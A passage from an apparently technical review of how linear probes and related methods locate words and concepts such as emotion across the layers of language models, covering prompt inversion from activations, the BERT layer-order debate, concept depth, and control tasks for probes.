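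R_lex = (1 − S_synonyms) / (1 − S_unrelated)

R_lex for the embeddings is below 1 only because synonyms have more similar embeddings than unrelated words, which is itself word-level meaning. It was 0.71 for GPT-2 and 0.82 for LLaMA-2-13B. R_lex was higher at the first layer in every left-to-right model they compared, and Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the effect is not merely inherited from the embeddings. But in GPT-2 the increase is only 0.02, and R_lex drops to 0.63 by the second layer. These numbers fit better with a word signal that enters with the embedding and that context gradually dilutes.

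The word signal also occupies few dimensions. Ait Hou and Hwa identified the main directions in which a word's activations differ from those of its synonyms. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1B, removing 20 of these directions, at most 1% of the dimensions, shrank the gap between the same-word and synonym pairs by 37 to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it. A concept direction can therefore be mostly separate from the word signal, as Houghton and colleagues found for the direction that separates nouns from verbs.

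Ait Hou and Hwa also examined sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a network finds without labels by learning to reconstruct activations from a few active units. Of the features active on their ambiguous words, 18 to 36% responded about equally to both meanings. They take these to be features for word form, but equal responses don't establish that. Their main example responds to 232 different words and is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly identify any particular word.

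Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) in the residual stream itself between two uses of a word, such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the device. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell back to 0.42. Llama-3.2-3B went from 0.48 to 0.55 and back to 0.48. GPT-2 Small showed the same pattern at a lower level, with averages of 0.07, 0.22 and 0.17.

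The model's late vectors for the two uses still differ in ways that affect its predictions, even though their cosine distance has shrunk, so the late layers do not simply return to the bare word. The model's next-token predictions for the two uses continued to diverge and differed most at the end. Scott and colleagues also copied the vector at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other. For words with unrelated meanings, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched the source sentence when the vector was copied in the late layers, compared with 23 to 34% in the early layers.

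It is less clear that the difference is one of word meaning. Close to the output, the vector at a position largely determines the prediction made there, so copying it should transfer the prediction whatever the vector encodes. Some of the distance must also come from differences between the sentences other than word meaning. In one of the example sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank" and can't affect the vector at "bank". As a control, Scott and colleagues reordered sentences, as in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances in Llama (0.22 in the middle layers, against 0.55). This rules out position as the whole explanation, but a word used with the same meaning in two unrelated sentences would have been a better comparison.

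### Why the text is always recoverable

When a probe fails to find a word, the activations almost certainly still contain the information about it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a left-to-right transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that any two different prompts give different vectors at the last token. Since the model computes the final vector from the activations at any earlier layer, the two prompts must also give different activations at that layer, taken over all positions.

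The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. All the model's operations are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so this function is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The first case is impossible here because some weights give the two prompts different vectors, for example weights that make an attention head attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector. Gradient descent can't change this, because its steps don't map any set of weights with positive measure into a set of measure zero.

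Somebody could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Computers also round numbers, which could cause collisions, so Nikolaou and colleagues searched for them directly. They found no collisions in any model or layer among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

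Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the prompt text from the activations of one layer. Their algorithm works from left to right. At each position, it tries candidate tokens after the text recovered so far, runs the model, and keeps the token that reproduces the observed vector. With GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position. The last vector alone identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work.

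Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2's last layer. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it ran longer and checked more candidates. Most failures were common function words, whose embeddings lie close together, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. A word like "happy" should therefore be among the easier ones to recover, even at the last layer.

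The word may still be hard to read. The algorithms need the model's weights and many trial runs, whereas a linear probe takes one weighted sum. The theorem also applies to concepts. If the activations at a layer determine the whole text, they also determine everything that follows from it, including whether somebody in it is happy. In that sense, both the word and the concept are present at every depth, even in the input embeddings, taken in order. But layers can differ in how easily a simple probe can read the word or the concept, and in whether the model uses them.

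## Do depth and stability show that a property is abstract?

The depth at which a probe first succeeds shows where information became easy to read, but it can't show when the information arrived, since a layer's activations determine the whole text. Many researchers still take depth as a sign of abstraction because they assume that early layers hold the surface of a text and late layers its meaning. A representation that barely changes across layers may also not mean the same thing at every layer, though it is easy to assume that it does.

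### The pipeline claim of 2019

The rule comes from studies of BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT processes a whole sentence at once and learns by filling in missing words. Older language software worked as a pipeline in which one program labelled each word's part of speech, the next worked out the grammar, and later ones dealt with meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They trained probes on eight tasks, giving each probe only the vectors of the words it had to label, so information about the rest of the sentence could reach it only through BERT.

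They located each task in depth in two ways. The first gives a probe a weighted average of all layers and lets it learn the weights. The average layer number under these weights is the task's "center of gravity". For the second, they trained a series of probes. The first could use only the input embeddings, and each later one could use one more layer. If Score(l) is the score with layers 0 to l, the gain from layer l is

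Δ(l) = Score(l) − Score(l−1)

and the task's expected layer is

Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

where both sums run from layer 1 to the last layer.

Both measures put the tasks in roughly the same order as the old pipeline. Parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The grammatical tasks mostly relied on a few layers, while the semantic ones used nearly the whole network.

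The expected layer leaves out every example that the input embeddings already solve. Suppose the embeddings solve 90% of the examples in one task and the rest are solved at layer 12, while in another task all of the examples are solved at layer 12. Both tasks have an expected layer of 12, although the first can be solved almost entirely from the words alone. Part-of-speech labelling is close to the first task, since 89% of the labels were already correct at layer 0.

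The two measures also put the same tasks at different depths. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were mostly in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, which let a probe guess many cases well before the model resolves the difficult ones. Early success on a semantic task may therefore reflect only its easy examples.

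The order holds on average, but single sentences can break it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying Toronto as the thing that somebody "smoked", although that role is normally identified later than the type of entity.

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, gave the best-known version of the rule, which places surface features in BERT's lower layers, syntactic features in the middle layers and semantic features in the upper layers. They trained probes for ten tasks on the special token that BERT places before every sentence. The table shows the percentage accuracy for six of these tasks.

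| Task | Category | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 94.2 | 82.9 | 69.5 | 3 |
| Which word the sentence contains | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 | 51.1 | 49.1 | 4 |
| Disturbed word order | syntactic | 50.3 | 74.4 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 9 |
| Tense | semantic | 82.2 | 87.6 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 9 |
| Singular or plural subject | semantic | 77.6 | 81.9 | 87.5 | 84.0 | 6 |
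| Randomly replaced noun or verb | semantic | 49.9 | 59.0 | 62.1 | 65.2 | 12 |

These numbers support the rule only loosely. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, calls the conclusion surprising because only one semantic task peaked at the last layer. Tense counts as semantic here, but a probe reads it with 82% accuracy after one layer, probably because English usually marks tense on the verb. Even with random weights, BERT reaches about 64%. Conversely, the probe for individual words does badly at layer 1 and best at layer 4, because it reads from the special token, which, like a full stop, is the same in every sentence.

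Depth also depends on how far apart the relevant words are. Jawahar and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict if a masked verb should be singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, the singular noun "cabinet" might lead to a wrong prediction. With no misleading noun between subject and verb, accuracy was 91% at layer 1. With four such nouns, it was 20% at layer 1 and peaked at 49% at layer 9. The grammatical rule is the same in both cases, but the average distance between subject and verb increased from 1.5 to 13.3.

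*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) makes this a general objection. Tasks differ in context length, the minimum number of tokens a model must process to get an example right, and this can reverse their order. Suppose task A has an expected layer of 2 for short-range examples and 8 for long-range ones, while task B has 3 and 9. A comes earlier at both ranges. But if 80% of A's examples and only 20% of B's are long-range, the averages are 6.8 for A and 4.2 for B, so A seems to come later. The study found this kind of reversal between grammatical links and the labelling of names. Changing the mix of examples could produce 196 different orders of seven tasks that Tenney and colleagues had used.

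Later studies have nonetheless found parts of the same order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports a similar sequence in a Dutch BERT, although the information for each task is spread over several layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025) finds that BERT builds small units, such as subject and object phrases, in lower layers than the overall structure of the sentence. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined both 2019 studies and concluded that a clean separation into surface, syntax and meaning lacks conclusive support. They found stronger regularities when they also considered token positions, training rounds and random seeds, so they doubt that layer depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

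The rule has another problem if "meaning" includes word-level meaning. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) compared how BERT groups words at each layer with existing groupings, including WordNet, a database of word meanings, and a word list from psychology. These two matched BERT's groups best at the embedding layer and the lower layers, and the match dropped steadily after the middle layers. Capitalisation, a surface property, matched worst in the lower layers and improved towards the top.

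### Is a deeper concept more abstract or just harder?

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, extended the idea to nine left-to-right models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families. They proposed that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. They trained a linear probe at every layer on nine yes-or-no datasets about facts, emotions and reasoning, which they rank in that order from least to most complex.

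To measure difficulty, they asked another model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, to answer the same questions directly. The table lists that model's accuracy alongside the shape of the probe curves in the nine models.

| Dataset | Category | Direct accuracy | Probe curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | emotion | 94% | rises towards the middle layers |
| STSA (film reviews) | emotion | 90% | rises towards the middle layers |
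| Cities (which country a city is in) | fact | 77% | rises towards the middle layers |
| HateEval (hate speech) | emotion | 76% | settles in shallow layers |
| StrategyQA (questions with hidden steps) | reasoning | 70% | weak, best in the middle |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | emotion | 66% | rises towards the middle layers |
| CommonClaim (common knowledge) | fact | 56% | settles in shallow layers |
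| Counterfact (true and false claims) | fact | 53% | slow rise, low accuracy |
| Coinflip (is the coin still heads up?) | reasoning | 51% | weak, best in the middle |

Jin and colleagues classify Counterfact, StrategyQA and Coinflip as complex and the other six datasets as easy. This split doesn't match the three categories, because both groups contain factual datasets. Cities and Counterfact include the same kind of claim, such as that a place is in a certain country, so the difference between their curves is very unlikely to come from how abstract the concepts are. One likely reason for the difference is that models have learned some facts much better than others.

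The reasoning is also partly circular. A dataset counts as easy if probes do well on it at an early or middle layer, so easy datasets need fewer layers by definition. The direct accuracies measure difficulty independently, but they don't match CommonClaim's classification as easy. LLaMA-3 gets only 56% right, the third-lowest score, yet the dataset counts as easy because its probe curve flattens early. A curve can flatten early because later layers add nothing that the probe can use.

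Coinflip shows how difficulty can be confused with abstraction. In each item, people flip a coin or leave it alone, and the question is whether it is still heads up. "Heads up" is a very concrete concept, but the model has to keep track of every flip to answer. Whether somebody in a text is happy is more abstract, yet in many texts a single word reveals it. Testing whether more abstract properties appear in deeper layers would require comparing abstract and concrete properties that are equally hard to read from the text, which these nine datasets don't allow.

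The depth at which a probe detects a concept can change even when the concept doesn't. Jin and colleagues put a meaningless string, "aaa" or "bbb", in front of each text, which doesn't make a review any less positive. Gemma-2B's probe accuracy curves for film reviews and sarcasm still shifted to deeper layers. Storing the model's weights with only 8 bits of precision also made probe accuracy rise more slowly across layers.

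The two numbers that summarise each curve also have problems. The "jumping point" is the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. A dataset that starts at 92% can't have one, because the next value would have to exceed 100%. The "converging point" is meant to mark where accuracy levels off, but the formula selects the deepest layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%, which on a long plateau is the last layer.

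*Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) comes closer to separating difficulty from the concept, because it studies concreteness throughout and varies only the difficulty. It used human ratings to build four contrasts for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. One compares the most concrete items with the most abstract, and the other three compare items closer together on the scale. Probes separated the extremes with high accuracy in shallow layers. The finer contrasts were harder, especially at the abstract end, and accuracy generally peaked in the middle layers before declining.

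A single direction could produce this pattern. Suppose the extreme groups lie 3 units apart along it and two neighbouring groups lie 0.5 units apart, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.98 for the extremes and 0.64 for the neighbours. If the standard deviation falls to 0.25 by the middle layers, the AUROC for the neighbours rises to 0.92. Someone looking for the first layer with an AUROC above 0.9 would then assign the same property to an early layer or a middle one, depending on which groups they compared.

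### Conflicting reports about emotion

Studies have also found emotion at different depths. In 2025, Palma and colleagues found emotions in the early layers, while Tak and colleagues found them in the intermediate ones. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, suspected that the two groups had used different texts and prompts. They trained probes on the last token of each prompt to distinguish six emotions, using several datasets and kinds of instructions. These are some of the probes' accuracies in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0.

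| Texts | Prompt | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model to evoke an emotion | no instruction | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Tweets | no instruction | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Tweets | instruction to identify the emotion | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Tweets | longer version of the instruction | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

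Without an instruction, probe accuracy on tweets peaks around layer 3 and then slowly declines, which would suggest that the model represents emotion early. With the short instruction, the same type of probe on the same model and tweets keeps improving until layer 25, which would suggest that the model represents emotion late. Probes also reach high accuracy at earlier layers on clearly written texts than on tweets.

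Maheswaran and Desarkar explain the difference by what the model has to predict. If the prompt asks for the emotion, later layers maintain and strengthen it at the last token because the answer depends on it. Otherwise, information that matters more for the next word can replace it. The longer instruction in the last row of the table, which they added to check whether prompt length explained their results, complicates this explanation. It asks for the same thing as the short instruction, but its curve looks almost like the curve without any instruction. Asking for the emotion is therefore not enough to keep it readable. Perhaps the wording also has to make the emotion the very next thing the model writes.

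Some evidence supports treating depth as a sign of abstraction. Maheswaran and Desarkar also computed a direction for each emotion from each dataset. In the early layers of Gemma-2-9B, directions for the same emotion from different datasets had little in common, and some pointed opposite ways. From the middle layers on, they became similar. Directions from the model-written texts also worked about as well on the other datasets as those datasets' own directions. This suggests that the later directions depend less on the peculiarities of one dataset, although the datasets could still share emotional vocabulary.

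### Several peaks for one concept

A property may become separable more than once across a model's layers, although all of these studies try to assign it to one depth. Henry, an independent researcher, examined this in the Concept Allocation Zone preprint. Its second version, from August 2026, corrects or withdraws several claims from the first. The preprint covers 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence.

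Henry had a model write 250 contrasting pairs of texts for each concept, recorded the last token's activations at every layer, and computed how far apart the two classes lie relative to their spread. When this separation is plotted by layer, each peak and the stretch between the low points on either side form one "zone". A concept has 2.20 zones per model on average (3.4 in the first version). In GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, for example, credibility peaks at layer 9 and more strongly at layer 45. A zone can be slight, because a peak counts if it stands out by as little as 0.5% of the curve's maximum.

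When a concept has two peaks, its directions at those peaks are related but far from identical. Across 34 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine between the shallow and deep directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Random directions would have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. The data don't show whether the two directions are separate representations or one that gradually turns.

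The shallow directions aligned no better than the deep ones with the input embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" and "dubious" for credibility. Henry had proposed this comparison to test the natural hypothesis that the shallow peak reflects words and the deep one the meaning of the whole text. Henry had predicted this before the analysis, and it implied that the shallow directions would align better. The cosine was about 0.02 at both depths, no higher than for random directions, and a statistical test found no difference between the depths (p = 0.82).

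This result is weak evidence about whether the shallow peaks are lexical, because even a direction made entirely of word embeddings could fail the test. Suppose a direction is the sum of 400 word embeddings, all of equal length and at right angles to each other. The sum is √400 = 20 times as long as one embedding, so its cosine with each embedding is only 1/20, or 0.05. With 2,500 words, the cosine is 0.02.

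Attention can also change the direction in which a model stores word information, as it did in Busigin and Pinter's experiments on split words. Even after the first layer, any information the last token holds about earlier words has passed through attention. Henry likewise suggests that a shallow direction could depend on which words are present without pointing towards any of their embeddings.

A positive result would also have been ambiguous. Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 2, use the same embedding table for input and output words. In such a model, a direction for an abstract property in a deep layer might align with the embedding of "reliable" only because the model is about to output that word.

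The other results on depth are also mixed. None of Henry's seven predictions held up in the second version, including the prediction that the concepts would appear in a similar order in every model. One exploratory result did link depth to abstraction, with more abstract concepts tending to have wider zones. This correlation was about 0.31 in a larger companion study with 17 concepts, but Henry had ranked the concepts by abstraction himself. The pairs for moral valence also mostly contrasted good with bad, rather than texts with and without a moral judgement, so a clear peak can belong to a different concept from the one in its label.

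### Stable geometry in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The study of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is especially useful because it both compares the vectors across layers and tests what they respond to. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the pattern of cosine similarities between the 171 vectors at 14 evenly spaced layers in the central part of the model. The pattern was fairly stable across most of these layers, particularly from the early-middle layers onwards.

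The structure of the emotion vectors also resembled human judgements. Their main axis correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because they expect that a simple embedding model, applied to the stories or even to the emotion words alone, might show a similar structure.

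If that is right, the pattern can't show whether a vector tracks words or situations. "Happy" and "glad" are similar words and describe similar situations, while "happy" and "terrified" differ in both respects. A layer that represented only the pleasantness and intensity of words could therefore have nearly the same pattern of cosines as a layer that represented what people in the text feel.

In the same study, two sets of vectors share a pattern but represent different things. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. From these, they computed one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other person. For each emotion, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. Yet the cosines among the 171 emotions were very similar in both sets, with "happy" close to "glad" in each.

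### What the emotion vectors respond to

Four experiments tracked the vectors' activity across the layers. Each changed the context while keeping most of the words the same, but some rule out word-based explanations better than others.

The first is the negation experiment, in which the vector at the emotion word separates the two versions only in later layers. At "now", the last word of the user's statement, even the early layers separate them. At the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply, the difference again appears only in later layers. So even within one text, there is no single depth at which the model resolves the negation. The early difference at "now" might also reflect just the presence of "not", since no other word differs between the versions.

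In the second experiment, a user writes that things in their marriage have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. The next sentence is the same in both versions and describes a big anniversary party with friends and live music. At the word "hard" or "good", the "happy" vector differs most between the versions in the early layers. In the sentence about the party, it differs in the late layers but hardly at all in the early ones. The late-layer difference in that sentence is largest at the word "throwing", and it becomes pronounced at the colon before the reply.

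The late layers clearly carry something forward from the first sentence, because the words about the party are identical. This could be an understanding of the marriage, or attention could have copied the pleasantness of "good" to later tokens, which would still be word-level meaning. A prefix that describes a bad or a good year without using pleasant or unpleasant words would separate the two explanations.

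The third experiment used 16 texts in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. At the emotion words, the matching vectors become active in the early layers and stay active. At a later reference such as "her", the activation of the vector for that person's emotion is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while that of the vector for the other person's emotion stays low.

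"Her" has no emotional meaning of its own, and both emotion words appear in the text, so averaging over the words would not favour the right one. The model must have connected each emotion with the right person. This makes the activity at "her" a contextual property but not a fully abstract one, since the text names the emotions and the model may retrieve little more than the meaning of the word "calm".

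The Tylenol experiment is the hardest to explain by the words in the prompt. The dangerous dose makes the "terrified" vector more active in the late layers but not in the early ones, although the user reports feeling great. The difference is largest at the colon before the reply. Copying the emotional meaning of a word can't produce this, because the only emotional words are positive and the same in both versions. The vector follows the danger of the dose rather than the feelings the user expresses, and detecting that danger requires information about safe doses.

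The vectors at the colon also relate less to the user and more to the reply. In a separate test with eight prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model continue each prompt for 20 tokens and measured the emotion vectors' activity during these replies. Activity at the colon correlated at 0.87 with activity during the reply, compared with 0.59 for the full stop at the end of the user's message. A late "happy" signal at the end of a prompt may therefore mean that the model is preparing a cheerful answer. This is also a contextual property, but it is different from whether somebody in the text is happy.

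A simple model shows how a direction can keep separating texts equally well while its content changes in this way. Suppose the score of a text at layer l is

score = aₗ · w + bₗ · c

where w is +1 if the emotion word is pleasant and −1 if it is unpleasant, and c is +1 if the person is happy and −1 if not. At an early layer, let a = 1 and b = 0, so only the word counts. At a late layer, let a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. In ordinary texts, happy people come with pleasant words, so w and c are equal and the score is +1 or −1 at both layers. Accuracy is perfect throughout. For "She was not happy", w is +1 and c is −1, so the score is +1 at the early layer and −0.8 at the late one.

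In this example, the direction could stay the same across layers. A model could first use it to represent the pleasantness of words and later use it to represent its interpretation of the text, so a direction that is readable at layer 2 may still have an abstract use at layer 30. Claude's vectors may change in both content and, to some extent, direction, because the pattern among them can stay stable even if their individual directions change.

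## Is the probe reading the layer or learning the vocabulary?

If a layer keeps each word recognisable, a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers have several checks for this, and the results sometimes differ on which layer represents a property best.

### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that many later studies have borrowed. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging. A probe receives the vector of one word in a sentence and has to choose among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task keeps the sentences, the vectors and the set of tags, and replaces the labels:

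1. Draw one tag at random for every word type in the vocabulary, with common tags coming up more often.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever its role in the sentence. If "run" draws the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective in both "a run" and "they run".
3. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy on new sentences from the accuracy of the probe for the real tags.

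The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A word's random tag is unrelated to its grammar or meaning, so the probe can learn the tags only by memorising the one assigned to each word. It can do no better than chance on words that were missing from its training sentences.

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers on top of input embeddings. These are the percentages for its first layer.

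| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but they differ greatly in how well they memorise the random ones. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 20 on the random ones. Shrinking that layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real tags and makes the probe much more selective. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not reliably improve selectivity.

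Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, so a probe with a single direction per label can still memorise many of them. A difference-in-means vector can also memorise labels. Suppose 400 words have random embeddings of length one in 4,000 dimensions, and each word is randomly labelled happy or unhappy. A word's own embedding then contributes 1 unit to its score in the correct direction, while the other 399 words contribute noise with a standard deviation of about √(399/4,000), or 0.32. The vector therefore gets more than 99% of the random labels right. Real embeddings overlap more than random ones, which would lower this figure.

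### A different best layer

Several studies had found that probes for parts of speech work slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes confirmed this, but they were more selective on the second layer.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
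| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

They suggest that the probe on the first layer gets more help from the words themselves. Words are easier to recognise there because the layer is closer to the embeddings, and recognising a word helps the probe predict its tag because most words have one usual part of speech. The probe on the second layer has less access to this shortcut and does almost as well, so it probably relies more on something the model has worked out. This is plausible, but the control task only shows that a probe can recognise words in the first layer, not that the probe for the real tags did so.

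The reversal also depends on the task. Hewitt and Liang describe the same pattern for all their probes on the task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. In their figures, however, only the probe with a hidden layer follows this pattern, with selectivity rising from −1.0 to 1.4, while the simpler probe's selectivity falls from 6.7 to 6.2.

In many models, words become harder to identify from deeper layers, so selectivity can rise with depth even when the probe predicts the property no better. If accuracy stays at 95% while control accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, selectivity rises from 25 to 45 points. Plotting both accuracies shows which one changed.

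Negative selectivity is just as ambiguous. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports it throughout training for two grammatical measures, one of which is the distance between a word and the word it depends on. Random labels for each word were easier to predict than these measures. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained, so they were learning something about the grammar. Low selectivity can also mean that the layer still encodes the word's identity, a possibility already raised for Li and Subramani's probes.

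### From single words to whole texts

The control task suits part-of-speech tagging because each vector belongs to one word, which nearly determines the label. A text about happiness contains dozens of words, so it is less clear what should get the random label.

A control that gives each text its own random label can expose a leak between training and test data, but it can't detect a probe that has learned the vocabulary. One text's random label doesn't help predict another's, so accuracy on new texts should stay at chance however well a layer preserves the words. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences, and its control probes scored between 49.8 and 50.2% on a task with two equally common answers, with no differences between layers. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) similarly gave each question about an image a random answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu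 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends control tasks as a standard but blurs the distinction by describing them as random labels for "inputs", without mentioning word types.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses better controls. Its probes separate successful from failed states in a model's chain of reasoning, but they might only be detecting how far along the chain a state is. One control therefore assigns the same random label to all states at a given position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position.

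Both controls can be applied to emotion by using keywords in place of positions. For the keyword control, the researcher identifies the emotion word in each text and assigns each distinct word a random label, so all texts with "glad" share one label. A probe can succeed on new texts only if the keyword can be identified from the readout position. The researcher should repeat the random assignment many times, because with ten keywords and two labels, the share of random labels that match the real ones has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

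The shuffled version is stricter. Suppose 100 texts contain "happy", and the person is happy in 80 of them. Shuffling the labels within this group preserves the 80 to 20 split but breaks the link to each text's content. The control probe can learn only that "happy" usually goes with happiness, which gives 80% accuracy. If the real probe reaches 95%, the keyword's identity and word-level meaning can't explain the difference, because both are the same in all 100 texts. Other words, such as "not", still could. In the chain-of-thought study, all 50 real probes in the main analysis outperformed this kind of control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

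This control requires keywords that occur in both classes. If "happy" appears only in happy texts, shuffling changes nothing, selectivity is zero at every layer, and the researcher cannot use this dataset to separate the keyword from the emotion.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks penalise probes for memorising words, although much of knowing a language is knowing individual words. They also point out that the optimal solution to a control task needs no learning, only a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data and the most common tag for unknown words. Random tags also remove the ambiguity found in real tagging, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same random tag. They conclude that researchers should use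 the most accurate probe available, however complex.

This is a good argument against choosing probes by their selectivity when the aim is to measure everything a layer reveals about parts of speech. It is weaker when the question is whether a direction represents happiness or a list of happy words. A memorised list is then one of the two hypotheses, so a researcher needs to know how much of the result it could explain.

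Their other objection affects every layer-wise profile. Processing a sentence can't add information about it, so for any property T,

I(T; layer) ≤ I(T; sentence)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The two sides are equal for the models discussed here, because their activations almost certainly determine the text. A perfect probe with access to all positions would therefore give every property a flat profile. Pimentel and colleagues accept that researchers may really care about how easily a probe can extract a property, but they argue that the field first needs a rigorous definition of ease.

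They also found that parts of speech depend surprisingly little on context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 given a fixed embedding of the word, and to 0.23 given its vector from a multilingual BERT. In six of eleven languages, BERT's vectors did no better than the fixed embeddings. Some of the estimated gains were negative, which is impossible in theory and shows how much limited training data distorts these estimates. A probe for parts of speech can therefore be very accurate while using little information beyond the word itself.

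Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, questioned the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. They replaced the separate classifier with a trained prefix, a series of artificial tokens that gets GPT-2 itself to output the tag. They compared this method with ordinary probes on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

| Probe | Real tags, trained model | Random tags, trained model | Real tags, random model | Random tags, random model |
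|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

In the trained model, the prefix learned the random tags best, so it has the lowest selectivity. In the model with random weights, it barely beat always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself. The two standard checks therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same probe. Li and colleagues' explanation is that accuracy on the random tags depends on the representation as well as on the probe, since it dropped sharply when they randomised the model's weights.

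Selectivity is therefore a poor measure of a probe alone. This dependence is useful for comparing layers, though, because control accuracy indicates how easily a given probe can recognise words in each one.

### How many bits the labels take

One way to define ease of extraction is to measure how much a probe has to learn before it does well. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine two people who both have the activations, while only one knows the labels and has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. They begin with a block of t₁ labels at full cost. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, and so on. The total length is

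L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next block. Confident correct predictions make the code short.

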